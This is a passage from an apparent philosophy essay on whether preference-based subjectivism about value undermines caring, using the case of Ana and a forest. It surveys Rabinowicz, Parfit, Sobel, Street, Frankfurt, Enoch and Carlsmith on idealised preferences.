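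On the satisfaction reading, the forest's survival is good in the actual world because it gives eighty people what they want. It has no value in the second world, where it satisfies nobody. On the object reading, the forest's survival is good for its own sake in both worlds, because the eighty actual people want it to survive in both.

Rabinowicz used this to answer the familiar objection that preference utilitarians seem to agree with common sense about nature, art and knowledge, but only by luck, since these things would be worthless if people had not happened to want them. He thought the objection succeeded against the satisfaction reading but not against his own.

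His answer depends on whether the eighty people wanted the forest to survive even where nobody cared about it. If thirty of them wanted it to survive only where somebody cared about it, its value in the second world would depend on the preferences of the other fifty. If all eighty felt that way, the object reading would also imply that the forest had no value there.

Rabinowicz admitted that he did not quite know how to argue that the wishes of a hundred actual people should settle what is good in a world that doesn't exist. He said that if we also took over the preferences of merely possible people, we would have far too many preferences, and they might cancel one another out. He also made a comparison with suffering, saying that we care about horrors that happen but are untroubled by those in merely possible worlds. He doubted that anyone could give a further reason for this.

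Judging each world only by the preferences people have in it would avoid that difficulty, but then the forest would be good in itself in one world and worthless in the other. Rabinowicz thought that this contradicted the idea of intrinsic value. Van Roojen (1996) replied that it need not, using Korsgaard's distinction between things that are good for their own sake and things whose value comes from their own nature. A forest could be good for its own sake in the actual world because people there want it, but not in the second world.

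### Counting the eighty

Brännmark found a problem with the participant model. A mother has one banknote and can put it in either of two collection boxes. Her husband wants to help free political prisoners, and each of her two children wants to save the rainforests. His preference is stronger than either child's but weaker than the two combined, so a preference utilitarian would expect her to give to the rainforests. But if she is a participant, she adopts her husband's preference, then the first child's, and then finds that she already has the second child's. Coming across the same reason twice doesn't make it stronger. By the same reasoning, eighty people who want the forest to survive might count for no more than one.

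Brännmark tentatively suggests that she take over each preference together with the experiences, beliefs and associations that give it its meaning. One child may love parrots and the other may have read a book about the Amazon, so their preferences would remain separate in her mind. This seems to work only to the extent that people differ. If eighty people wanted the forest to survive for exactly the same reasons and with the same memories, most utilitarians would still think it mattered that there were eighty of them.

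Rabinowicz also had to answer John Rawls's objection that utilitarians treat many people as if they were one, so that one person's weak preference simply gives way to another's stronger one. He replied that even a single person doesn't always settle a conflict between, say, friendship and ambition by comparing the strength of her desires. Other people's preferences can remain distinct in the participant's mind, as considerations she has to reconcile. This picture of deliberation is more attractive, but it makes the theory less definite. If strength and numbers don't settle the matter, we can't be sure that eighty people who want to keep the forest outweigh twenty who want to clear it.

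### Whether the object reading is still utilitarian

Suppose everyone in the second world wants to replace the forest with a golf course. On the satisfaction reading, they should build it. On the object reading, the forest may still be worth keeping, even though nobody would benefit from it. Van Roojen thought a theory that could recommend keeping it would not be a form of preference utilitarianism. McNaughton and Garrard agreed, and added that on the object reading even a world without sentient beings could be valuable if actual people preferred it.

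Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, thought the object reading was really an "objective list" theory, on which various things are good in themselves, joined to a claim about where their goodness comes from. The list might include forests, knowledge and equality, and it needn't mention preferences. Rabinowicz replied that no sharp line separates a theory of what value is from a theory of which things have it. The claim that preferences constitute value is about the nature of value, but it has consequences for what is valuable. He also pointed out that people who discuss preference utilitarianism often have something like the object reading in mind.

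McNaughton and Garrard thought this missed the point, because preferences play different roles in the two theories. On the satisfaction reading, satisfied preferences are what is good. On the object reading, preferences determine what is good without being part of it. I think they are right, and that the object reading is at best a very unusual kind of utilitarianism. But Ana isn't worried about whether her theory counts as utilitarian. She would like the feature Tännsjö regards as a defect, since it lets her put the forest on her list of good things and leave herself off.

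Van Roojen raised a difficulty that matters more to Ana. He suspected that the object reading appeals to people because they think others are good judges of what is valuable. If so, we should rely on people's preferences when they are well informed and thinking clearly. If actual and possible people would agree under those conditions, there is no need to privilege the actual ones. If they would disagree, there is no good reason to privilege the actual ones, and we should accept that value is relative. Ana might go further and conclude that if preferences are only evidence of what is valuable, something else makes it valuable, and premise 1 is false.

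### Whether rigid fixing removes the worry

Danielsson thought that if value stays the same however preferences vary, it doesn't depend on preferences. Rabinowicz changed his position in response. He said that we normally take our own preferences for granted and talk about value without qualification, but we can also ask what would be good relative to other preferences, and then we can see that value depends on them. If nobody in the second world wants the forest to survive in any world, and we let their preferences determine what is good, the forest is worthless in both worlds.

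| Whose preferences count | The forest in the actual world, where 80 of 100 want it | The forest in the second world, where nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction reading: the people in each world | Its survival gives eighty people what they want, and that is what is good | No value |
| Object reading: the people in the actual world | Good for its own sake | Good for its own sake |
| Object reading: the people in the second world | No value | No value |

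Rigid fixing removes one form of the worry. Ana may have been troubled by the thought that the forest would have been worthless if nobody had cared about it. She can now reject that thought without giving up the view that value rests on preference. But she may also have believed that people's caring played no part in making the forest worth caring about. Rigid fixing doesn't restore that belief, as the last row of the table shows. The only thing that favours the second row over the third is that its preferences happen to be ours.

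The comparison with the metre is also less reassuring than it looks. An umbrella has a length before anyone chooses a unit, and people with a longer standard would give the same length a different number. On the object reading, the forest has no value before anyone prefers anything, so two standards would have nothing in common to measure. If "good" works like "metre", the people of the two worlds don't contradict each other when some call the forest's survival good and the others deny it, because they use the word differently. That is hard to believe of people who disagree about whether to cut down a forest.

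McNaughton and Garrard observe that philosophers similarly fix what counts as green by how things look to actual human beings, and can do so without denying that things really are green. Rabinowicz assumed that his view required value to be something we project onto the world, but McNaughton and Garrard could not see why. If they are right, Ana could accept rigid fixing and still regard the forest's value as a real feature of it, though one that depends on a response twenty of the hundred people don't share.

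Ana is afraid that she and the rest of the eighty will stop wanting the forest to survive once they understand where its value comes from. That would change their actual preferences, which are the ones that fix value. Perhaps their earlier wishes would still count, in which case the forest would remain good. Rabinowicz's argument doesn't settle this, because it is about what people want in other possible worlds.

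Under the participant model, Ana could try to take over the wishes of the other seventy-nine if her own weakened, but Brännmark doubts that anyone can take over a bare preference. He imagines a machine that implants preferences in people's brains, and expects that the preferences would vanish almost as fast as they arrived, because they would be unconnected to anything else in the person's mind. So Ana would have to take over the beliefs behind the other people's wishes too. He warns that some of those beliefs may conflict with her own, and that she may then discard the preferences that came with them. There would be such a conflict if the others want the forest to survive because they think its value doesn't depend on what anyone wants, since Ana has given up that belief.

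### Singer's change of view

Peter Singer, for many years the best-known preference utilitarian, eventually stopped basing value on preferences. According to Philosophize This!'s *The moral evolution of a philosopher*, he began as an emotivist, believing that moral judgements express feelings. Under Hare's influence he came to see them as prescriptions. He later became an objectivist and a hedonist, believing that only the feelings of conscious beings are good or bad in themselves. In 2011 he told an audience in Oxford that he was reconsidering the foundations of his view.

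Parfit's *On What Matters* contributed a good deal to this, as did Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian whom Singer admires most. In the Hear This Idea interview *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*, Singer recommended books by both men and discussed why he had changed his mind about moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes.

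One of his reasons was that preferences might be irrational. Suppose a man knows all the facts and still prefers, for no further reason, a day of agony next month to a mild headache today. If his preference is a mistake, something other than his preferences must make it one. The other reason was that some ethical truths, above all that suffering is undesirable, seemed to him self-evident to anyone who thinks about them. On this view, Hare should have told his Swiss guest what Parfit wanted him to say.

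Many people who think about intense pain will find this convincing. Kahane's doubt still applies, because the badness of suffering might seem self-evident even if nothing were objectively bad. A subjectivist could also say that suffering seems so obviously bad because almost everyone wants it to stop. And even if suffering is objectively bad, hedonists need a separate argument to show that only feelings can be objectively good or bad.

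Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, long before he came to believe in objective moral truths, so he evidently didn't need that belief to care about animals. Ana would gain less than she might hope by adopting his later view. As a hedonist, she could say that the suffering of the monkeys in the forest was bad whatever anyone preferred, but she could no longer say that the forest's survival was good for its own sake.

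## How subjectivists answer

Instead of following Singer, Ana could keep her subjectivism and look for a mistake in the undermining argument. As a subjectivist, she accepts premise 1, that preferring a thing constitutes its value, so she has to reject one of the other three: that people who care about a thing think it would merit their care even if they didn't care about it (premise 2), that accepting premise 1 means giving up this thought (premise 3), or that care loses its claim on a person when it loses its supposed ground (premise 4).

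### Thinking about the forest and not about the wish

When Ana decided how much to give, she used to think about the species in the forest and how close the loggers had come, not about her own wants. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Backgrounding desire* (1990) that people can deliberate like this even if there is a desire behind everything they do. A man who takes his umbrella because it is raining is acting on a belief, though he may not notice that he has it. In the same way, a desire in the background can move a person to act while she thinks only about the thing she wants.

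Mark Schroeder made this part of a theory of reasons in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). In his example, Ronnie wants to dance, and his reason to go to a party is that there will be dancing. His desire explains why the dancing is a reason for him, but it isn't part of the reason, so he can think only about the dancing without overlooking any part of his reason.

If Pettit, Smith and Schroeder are right, people can care about things without having the thought that premise 2 attributes to them. When Ana thought about the forest, she did not think about her own wish. She may have had no view about whether her wish made a difference, though looking back she may conclude that she believed it made none.

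Objectivists can start from the same observation. According to Darwall's *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (2003), Jonathan Dancy argues that desiring a thing is never itself a reason to pursue it. If people weigh only facts about forests and parties, perhaps those facts are reasons on their own and wanting adds nothing. Schroeder can ask why the dancing then gives no reason to Bradley, who hates it. Kirwin would answer that Ronnie sees something in dancing that Bradley misses. Both sides can explain why people deliberate as they do, so the observation doesn't favour either.

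Ana also has a difficulty that Ronnie doesn't, because she has started to think about her wish. When the man with the umbrella notices that he believes it is raining, he can look out of the window, and his belief doesn't make it rain. If Ana looks at the forest again, she will find the same species, but she now thinks that they count only because people care about them. It may be good advice to put this out of her mind and go back to thinking about the species, but that won't help her if the question comes back.

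### Doing without outside backing

Sharon Street, who thinks value comes from the attitudes of people who value things, replied to Parfit in *Nothing "Really" Matters, but That's Not What Matters*. She grants that nothing matters independently of everyone's attitudes, but she thinks we can do without that kind of mattering because things still matter to us. So she denies premise 4. Ana wants to know whether she is right to care about the forest, and will accept only an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. Street thinks Ana needn't demand such an answer.

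It is also unclear how much such an answer would help her. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) grants for the sake of argument that there are moral truths independent of our minds and that we know many of them. He argues that knowing such a truth about what we ought to do still doesn't settle what to do. Suppose Ana had a completely reliable book that listed the forest's survival among the things with independent value. She could read the entry and still wonder whether to send the money. If so, the independent fact was not what settled the matter for her before, and she can manage without it.

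Objectivists will reply that someone who reads the entry, believes it and still wonders what to do has failed to understand it. And if mattering means mattering objectively, as on the route to nihilism that Kahane describes, what matters to us subjectively is irrelevant. According to a review of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection of essays on Parfit's work, Parfit thought that nothing would really matter if some of his opponents' theories were true.

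Street therefore has to deny that "matters" means "matters objectively", and she may be right. But even if she is wrong, it doesn't follow that Ana should stop caring. If nothing matters and there are no reasons to do anything, Ana has no reason to cancel her donation either. At worst, she loses the right to say that her donation is justified.

Simon Blackburn's reply goes further, since he thinks that Ana can keep the thought that the forest merits her care whether or not she cares. Blackburn believes that moral judgements express attitudes. Critics have objected that on his view people without the right attitudes have no obligations. He replies by distinguishing claims that are easy to confuse:

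- If we hadn't had certain feelings, we would not condemn parents who neglect their children.
- Parents who lack those feelings are likely to neglect their children.
- Parents who lack those feelings have no obligation to look after their children.

Blackburn accepts the first two and finds the third shocking. He thinks parents have obligations because their children are dependent and have needs. A parent who stops caring still has those obligations, just as a debtor who stops caring still owes the money. He also imagines a society that admires neglectful parents, and thinks its admiration makes things worse, because neglect is wrong for what it does to the child. He allows that etiquette is different. Where people take a return gift as an insult, giving one really is rude.

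Applied to Ana, this is a denial of premise 3. She can say that if she had never come to love forests, she would not now be protesting against the loggers. She can also say that the loggers would be doing wrong even if she didn't love forests, since she is judging that situation by the attitudes she actually has. (Rabinowicz's rigid fixing has a similar effect.)

A subjectivist who gives this reply may concede more than she wants to. Blackburn explains why neglect is wrong by pointing to the child, not to his own feelings, so he is hardly defending premise 1. An objectivist will also ask what makes Blackburn right and the people who admire neglect wrong. Blackburn can only give his own verdict and cite the child's suffering. He thinks that is all anyone can do, but a person who wanted her values to have backing beyond her own verdict still won't have it.

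### What ice cream shows

Premise 4 seems to rely on a general principle that a favourable attitude gives a person reasons only if something else justifies it. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, finds this principle implausible in matters of taste. Suppose a man likes flannel pyjamas better than cotton ones and has no false beliefs about either. His liking the flannel ones better gives him a reason to choose them, and learning that nothing else justifies this preference would not make him hesitate to do so.

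Sobel thinks that in choices like this, an option can benefit a person only if she would like or favour it, at least when she is rational and knows what it is like. He calls this the Minimal Resonance Constraint. He doesn't extend it to everything that is good for people, because many philosophers would reject the wider claim from the outset.

Parfit thought that subjective theories were "built on sand", since every chain of desire-based reasons starts with a desire that the person has no reason to have. He concluded that on these theories nothing matters. But Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, points out that Parfit also thought we have no reason to like or dislike the sensations we do, and that these likes and dislikes nevertheless give us reasons. So Parfit could not consistently hold that an attitude gives reasons only if there are reasons for it.

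Some objectivists answer that a person's reason to eat chocolate comes from the enjoyment. But many of them, including Parfit, think that an experience is enjoyable only because the person likes it. Chris Heathwood accepts this and says that the reason comes from the combination of having the experience and wanting it while it lasts. He thinks this combination is a good state to be in whether or not anyone wants to be in it. Sobel replies that the reason still comes entirely from the wanting, because on Heathwood's account it makes no difference what the experience is like as long as the person wants it. Heathwood may be right about what we should call good, but the reason would still depend on an attitude for which the person has no reason, which is all a critic of premise 4 needs to show.

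Taste is a limited model for Ana's case. The man in the shop never thought that flannel merited his liking, so he had no supposed ground to lose. If he stopped liking flannel, he would buy cotton and think no more about it. The example shows that an attitude can give reasons without a ground, which removes the best general support for premise 4. But it doesn't show what happens to an attitude when someone who believed it had a ground stops believing so.

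A taste also makes no claim on other people. Sobel admits this is a problem for subjectivists when they turn to morality. Everyone seems to have a strong reason not to steal a homeless person's gloves and shoes on a freezing night, but subjectivism can't guarantee that someone has a reason not to steal them if holding back would serve nothing they care about. Sobel thinks we overestimate how universal such reasons are, because nearly everyone has some sympathy with other people and wrongdoers who get caught usually suffer for it. Many people also expect rewards or punishments after death, and children's stories teach that evil never pays.

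This may explain much of our confidence about the gloves. It works less well for the forest, because indifference to rainforests is common and rarely leads to punishment. A subjectivist who thinks reasons depend on each person's attitudes must accept that an indifferent logger may have no reason to spare the forest. So if Ana thought the forest had a claim on everybody, she has to give up that belief, even if its claim on her survives.

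### Frankfurt on love

Harry Frankfurt agreed with subjectivists that value can start with the person, but he compared valuing to love rather than taste. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argued that we make things important to ourselves by caring about them. Parents usually love a newborn without first judging it worthy, and because they love the child, its life is immensely important to them. Love therefore doesn't require a prior belief in the worth of its object, so premise 2 is false of love. Frankfurt would also reject premise 4, because he thought that love itself gives the lover her reasons.

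On his account, someone who cares about a thing wants it, wants to go on wanting it, and would resist if she felt the desire fading. This fits Ana better than the comparison with pyjamas, because she is afraid that her concern for the forest will fade, and a person who merely happened to want something would not be afraid of that.

Objectivists argue that people can care about things that aren't worth caring about. Frankfurt discussed a man who cares about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. He accepted that the man makes the cracks important to himself by caring about them, and that this is some kind of mistake, because the man has no need for them to be important to him. In effect, judged by his other concerns, this one is a waste of his time. On this account, a man who cared about nothing except the cracks would be making no mistake. Wolf would still deny that such a life is meaningful,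 because its object is unworthy.

Parents are also the easiest case for Frankfurt, because most of them could not stop loving their children if they tried. Hardly anyone asks for a justification of a love she can't give up. Ana's love for the forest is probably weaker, and she can easily imagine herself without it. Frankfurt can tell her that her reasons last as long as her love does, and that since she cares about the forest, she has reason to keep her love alive, perhaps by visiting it. If she stopped caring, though, his theory would give her no reason to start again.

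### The Agony Argument

In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that subjective theories of reasons must be false because of what they imply about pain. A simple version of the argument has two premises:

- We all have reason now to avoid our own future agony, even if we have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
- Subjective theories cannot account for this reason.

Parfit concluded that we should reject all subjective theories. Suppose a man knows that something will put him in agony next month. He has thought clearly about what the agony will be like, yet he has no desire to avoid it. Parfit thought that, on subjective theories, this man has no reason to avoid the agony, even by taking an easy precaution. This case is more awkward for subjectivists than that of the amoralist. Many of them accept that a thief may have no reason to be honest, but it would be very odd to say that a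 man may have no reason to avoid agony.

The man will certainly want the agony to stop when it starts. Parfit agreed that a sensation counts as agony only if the person dislikes it intensely. But he thought that subjectivists couldn't use this, because disliking a sensation is not the same as desiring to be rid of it, and because subjective theories appeal only to present desires.

Parfit separated dislikes from desires partly because we can dislike only a sensation we are now having, whereas we can want to avoid a future one. He also pointed out that a desire to be free of a disliked sensation can be fulfilled in two ways, because the sensation may stop or we may stop minding it, while a dislike can't be fulfilled at all. Sobel replies that this shows only that disliking a pain differs from wanting not to be in a state one dislikes. Disliking could still be another kind of desire, directed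 at the feeling itself. For example, it is hard to see how we could find out which of two experiences a person likes more except by asking which she would prefer to have for the way it feels.

Roger Crisp offers an apparent case of preferring something without liking it. Someone who has never felt serious pain might want to feel it for its novelty, without enjoying it at all. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new and not because of how it feels. He adds that even if likings aren't desires, a theory that rests all reasons on what people happen to like and want is plainly a form of subjectivism.

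The restriction to present desires matters more. Sobel grants that a person can foresee agony vividly and remain unmoved. He therefore adds the Reasons Transfer Principle: if I will later have a reason to get something, I have a reason now to help bring that about. The man will have a strong reason next month to escape the agony, so he has a reason to take the precaution today.

Parfit thought that subjectivists had no right to such a principle because, in his view, they can require people to deliberate well but can't tell them what to want. Sobel answers that subjectivists who accept the principle aren't telling anyone what to want. It applies only if a person will come to like or dislike something, and it requires her to take account of that in advance. Subjectivists already accept requirements of this sort. They can say that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should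 prefer tea to water, without recommending any of the three. If Parfit would call the resulting theory objectivist, Sobel is happy to give up the label, because all our reasons would still come from attitudes we have no reason to have.

Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, defends subjectivism with a different argument. On his theory, a thing is desirable if we would desire it when fully informed and rational. A fully rational person can form beliefs for good reasons and can get what she desires, but these capacities can conflict, as in wishful thinking. Smith argues that they fit together only if she also desires, for its own sake, that nothing interfere with her using them now or later. Agony would interfere, so she would want to avoid it. Smith reaches this conclusion without assuming that agony is bad, and he thinks Parfit was wrong to believe that subjectivists can reach only conclusions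 they have already assumed.

The argument depends on a disputable account of rationality. Its more obvious fault is that it makes agony something to avoid because agony stops people thinking and acting, when most people would say that the main thing wrong with agony is how it feels. Smith suggests that this interference may distinguish agony from ordinary pain, in which case a terrible pain that left a person able to think and act would not count as agony. Sobel's principle is better here because it starts from the fact that the man will hate what he feels.

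Sobel does more to show that subjectivists can accept the principle than to show that it is true, and he discusses several difficulties with it. Thomas Nagel suggested that whatever justifies caring about my own later desires might equally justify caring about other people's. Sobel replies that a person lasts through time, so her later concerns are hers in a way that other people's are not. He says less about a decent man who knows he will become vicious and badly want to torture someone. The principle seems to give this man a reason to help his later self, and Sobel concedes that such cases need more discussion.

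Another objection concerns past desires. Suppose a boy of five wants to drive a fire engine when he is fifty. If future desires can give us reasons now, it may seem that the boy's wish should give him a reason at fifty, which is absurd if he lost interest decades ago. Sobel observes that this principle is compatible with the view that a desire gives rise to reasons only if it is for something at the time of the desire. The boy's wish was about a distant future, so on that view it never gave him a reason.

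That solution would leave Ana with no reason to give to the fund except whatever satisfaction she gets from giving, because her wish that the forest survive long after she is dead is also a present desire about a distant future. Sobel mentions the view only to show that his principle can accommodate it. But a subjectivist who wants to hold that Ana's wish gives her reasons needs some other way to dismiss the boy's. The most natural is to say that a desire stops giving reasons once the person has abandoned it, which means that Ana's reasons would end if she lost interest in the forest.

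Unless something like Smith's argument works, the Agony Argument therefore succeeds against theories that count only what a person wants now or would want now after deliberation. It fails against theories that also count her future likes and dislikes. Sobel suspects that Parfit's real target was Bernard Williams's claim that a reason must be able to motivate a person who deliberates soundly. Parfit may still be right that agony is bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, but subjectivists can agree that the man should take the precaution.

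### Judging a thing good and wanting it

All these replies assume that value rests on wanting or liking. A subjectivist could instead say that a thing is good for a person because she judges it good for her. The philosopher Dale Dorsey holds a version of this view, known as judgement subjectivism. A recovering addict may badly want a drug that he does not value, and Dorsey thinks it would be perverse to call the drug good for him. Dorsey therefore ties what is good for people to what they value, and he understands valuing as a belief. On his theory, a thing is good for a person if she would believe it good for her once she had fully considered what it is like and her beliefs about her good were coherent.

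In *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, Kelley (2021) tests this theory on two people who come to believe, after a graduate seminar, that nothing is good or bad for anyone, and who never give up that belief. Felicity has a happy marriage and loving children. She publishes widely, becomes an expert pianist and dies painlessly at eighty-five with her family around her. Mallory's captors torture her every day in a secret prison, her partner divorces her and her children despise her.

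According to judgement subjectivism, nothing that happened after the seminar was good for Felicity or bad for Mallory, so those years went equally well for both. Kelley takes this to refute the theory, since nobody can make torture harmless by becoming convinced of a philosophical view. A desire theory avoids this result because most of Felicity's desires were satisfied and almost none of Mallory's were, whatever they believed about value.

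Requiring Felicity's judgements to be fully informed doesn't solve the theory's problem. If the information includes facts about what is good for her, those facts must already hold before she makes the judgement that is supposed to create them. If the information excludes those facts, she may learn everything else and still judge that nothing is good for her.

Kelley then changes the story so that Felicity has no settled opinion about well-being. She notices that she doesn't believe anything is good for her. Reading the literature then convinces her of judgement subjectivism, and she correctly infers that nothing is good for her. In this case, knowing where value comes from leaves her with nothing of value, although she has made no mistake by the theory's own standards.

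If Ana held this theory about her own good, she might, in a low moment, add the premise that only objective value counts and conclude that nothing is good for her. If that judgement survived reflection, the theory would make it true. On a theory based on wanting or liking, the same judgement would be false as long as she wanted or enjoyed anything, and her friends could tell her so. Sobel prefers such a theory for a simpler reason. It is natural to say that chocolate is better for me because I like it more, and much less natural to say that it is better for me because I believe it is.

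A theory based on wanting, however, has to deal with the addict. It also allows things to be good for Felicity only because she goes on wanting them. To the objection that nobody could marry and raise children without believing that this was good for her, Kelley replies that Felicity may simply want pleasure for its own sake and expect these things to bring it. Since she is a fictional character, he says, the explanation needs only to be coherent. That is enough to refute judgement subjectivism. But a living person who stopped believing that anything was good might want much less than before, and a desire theory would then imply that less could be good for her.

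### Preferences that these replies cannot protect

None of the subjectivists' replies gives the man who broke his yearly fast a reason to start again, since he wanted to fast only if fasting had independent value. When he deliberated, he thought about the fast and not about himself, as Pettit and Smith would expect, but its independent value was one of the features he had in mind. Street can tell him that he needn't demand outside backing, but that demand was part of what he wanted, so he couldn't drop it and keep the same wish. The comparison with taste doesn't help him because he never liked being hungry, and any devotion he had was to something he now thinks does not exist.

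T. M. Scanlon, whom Smith quotes, thinks that a large class of attitudes, including desire, hope, admiration and respect, is sensitive to judgements about reasons. Roughly, an ideally rational person would come to have such an attitude when she judged that there were sufficient reasons for it, and it would "extinguish" when she judged that there were not. If he is right about desire, subjectivists have to persuade people that facts about the forest are still good reasons to care about it, which they can't do with someone who accepts only independent value as a reason.

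Parfit seems to have been such a person about his own work. He held that normative truths are irreducible, meaning that they can't be restated as facts of another kind, such as facts about what people want. He wrote that if he was wrong about this, he and two earlier philosophers, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, "would have wasted much of our lives". Schroeder discusses this view in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?* and argues that Parfit's life was not wasted. But if Parfit wanted to do moral philosophy only on the condition that there were irreducible truths to find, telling him that his work mattered to him and to many of his readers would not have met that condition.

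## Whether idealised preferences help

If a thing is valuable for Ana simply because she now wants it, she can hardly be wrong about what is valuable for her. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to simple relativism on this ground. If whatever a person disapproves of is wrong for her, she can't make moral progress, and she has no reason to reflect, because she is already as discerning as she could be.

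People sometimes want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail. People may also not want things they would enjoy. Someone who would love pineapple, for example, may have no wish to taste it. Many subjectivists therefore base value on idealised preferences, though they disagree about how a person's actual preferences need improving.

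In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant information, while nobody praises, threatens or lectures her, and a desire is rational if it survives. For example, a man may dislike manual work only because his parents looked down on it, and the dislike may fade once he has clearly pictured a carpenter's day.

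Peter Railton asked what an informed person would want for his uninformed self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his ill self to want clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis held that to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value the drug. According to Lewis, a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully and accurately as possible.

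These theories share a general form:

> X is valuable for A if and only if, and because, A would favour X after procedure P.

P might be Brandt's therapy, Railton's full information or Lewis's exercise of the imagination, and "favour" covers whichever attitude the theorist thinks is important. The words "and because" exclude objectivists, who could agree that a fully informed person would favour exactly the valuable things, but would say that she favours them because they are valuable.

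### What the formula gives back

Suppose that after a year of overwork, Ana stops caring about anything beyond the next weekend. On a theory that counts only present wishes, the forest is no longer valuable for her. On the formula, it still is if she would favour its survival once she had rested and remembered what the forest is like. So the forest can merit her care even when she doesn't care about it, which is one of the things she feared she had lost. She can also visit the forest or read about its species, and might find out that she was wrong to lose interest.

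That is an improvement, but like rigid fixing, it still bases the forest's value on somebody's attitudes, here the ones Ana would have in other circumstances.

It is also unclear why those other attitudes should have authority over her. Suppose a reliable psychologist told Ana that after P she would prefer a golf course. She could believe him and go on defending the forest. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* quotes Allan Gibbard's remark that when we reason towards a decision, we have to think as if some properties included a "conclusive to-be-doneness". What Ana would want after P is an ordinary psychological fact, and it doesn't seem to have this to-be-doneness. Street would answer that nothing has it and that Ana should stop looking for it, but Ana could do that without idealising her preferences.

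The idealised preferences would look less arbitrary if everyone who went through P ended up favouring the same things. Michael Smith hoped for this in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he argued that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational people would converge in their desires. That would require reasoning to be able to correct intrinsic desires (what people want for its own sake). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith now says that the 1994 book gave the wrong account of how intrinsic desires are open to criticism, and that a better one would start from what it is to be an agent. So it has not yet been shown that fully rational people would converge.

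### Why correct a watch?

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If I want to know the time, it makes sense to put a new battery in my watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and would never need correcting. In the same way, if Ana's wishes make the forest valuable, it is hard to see why they need correcting. If they do, they seem to have been a means of detecting a value that was already there.

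A subjectivist could say that idealised preferences give more believable answers than actual ones. Enoch thought this was not enough, because many theories could be adjusted to give believable answers, and we need some further reason to accept one of them. So he thought subjectivists faced a dilemma. Their view gives them a reason to rely on people's actual desires, which leads to absurd results, but their only good reason to idealise those desires is one that an objectivist would give.

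Lewis had suggested another reason, that the formula matches what people do. When we aren't sure whether something would be good, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent value to detect. He conceded that his argument causes no trouble for a theorist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary notion of value. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in roughly that spirit, so this is a large concession. But it won't comfort Ana, because she misses the ordinary notion.

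Sobel's main reply is that P does aim at something already there, though not at a value. He compares it with a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil her opinion of the first one. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer or thinking she ought to prefer a particular one. They only want her to know what each ice cream is like to eat.

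Similarly, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage. Sobel thinks her desire is, in a sense, for the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, which gives a subjectivist a reason of her own to prefer them.

He also denies that subjectivists naturally begin with actual desires. Enoch thought that a person's good would be alien to her unless it was connected to her actual desires. But people can feel alienated from desires they actually have, as unwilling addicts do. And it makes sense for a tourist to ask local people about restaurants, even though he doesn't yet have the desires he might form on hearing their answers.

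Enoch maintained his position in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. He agrees that subjectivists should idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most of them do.

Sobel seems to have answered the watch argument as far as information is concerned. A subjectivist can care about the difference between wanting a thing and wanting what one wrongly takes it to be. Sobel's reply doesn't obviously justify other improvements that theorists have proposed, such as making people calmer, more sympathetic or more consistent. A jealous man, for example, may know exactly what his rival's ruin would be like and still want it.

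The reply also does not remove Ana's worry. She could know the forest as well as anyone and still be troubled that its value rests on her wanting it.

### Galaxy Joe

Understanding every option accurately would take a lot of information, and it may be impossible for one person to have all of it at once. Sobel himself had argued earlier that nobody could properly compare all her possible first kisses, because after several she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

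Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, sets this difficulty aside and asks what a person who knew everything would be like. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world filled with patterns of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain to ordinary Joe what is so good about it, but suggests it is a bit like happiness. When ordinary Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

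The ordinary Joe can create either that world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. He likes the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. According to the formula, galaxy Joe is right if procedure P produced him, but if another procedure did, his peculiar tastes have no authority over what ordinary Joe should choose.

So Joe needs to know which idealising procedure P is. People's basic values are muddled and in conflict, so P can't just give him more information and leave his values alone. Subjectivists use it to settle what those values are. But a blow to the head can also change what a person wants. A subjectivist has to explain why the blow doesn't count as idealisation, and she can't say that it leads the person away from the truth about value, because on her view P determines that truth.

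Carlsmith's milder example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes.

If Joe's present attitudes decide what P is, he may be torn between several procedures, and he could never discover that he had chosen the wrong one. It is also unclear why his wishes about procedures should overrule everything else he wants. Carlsmith describes a woman who has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most of us would side with the wish, but both are desires, and a subjectivist needs some reason to give one priority.

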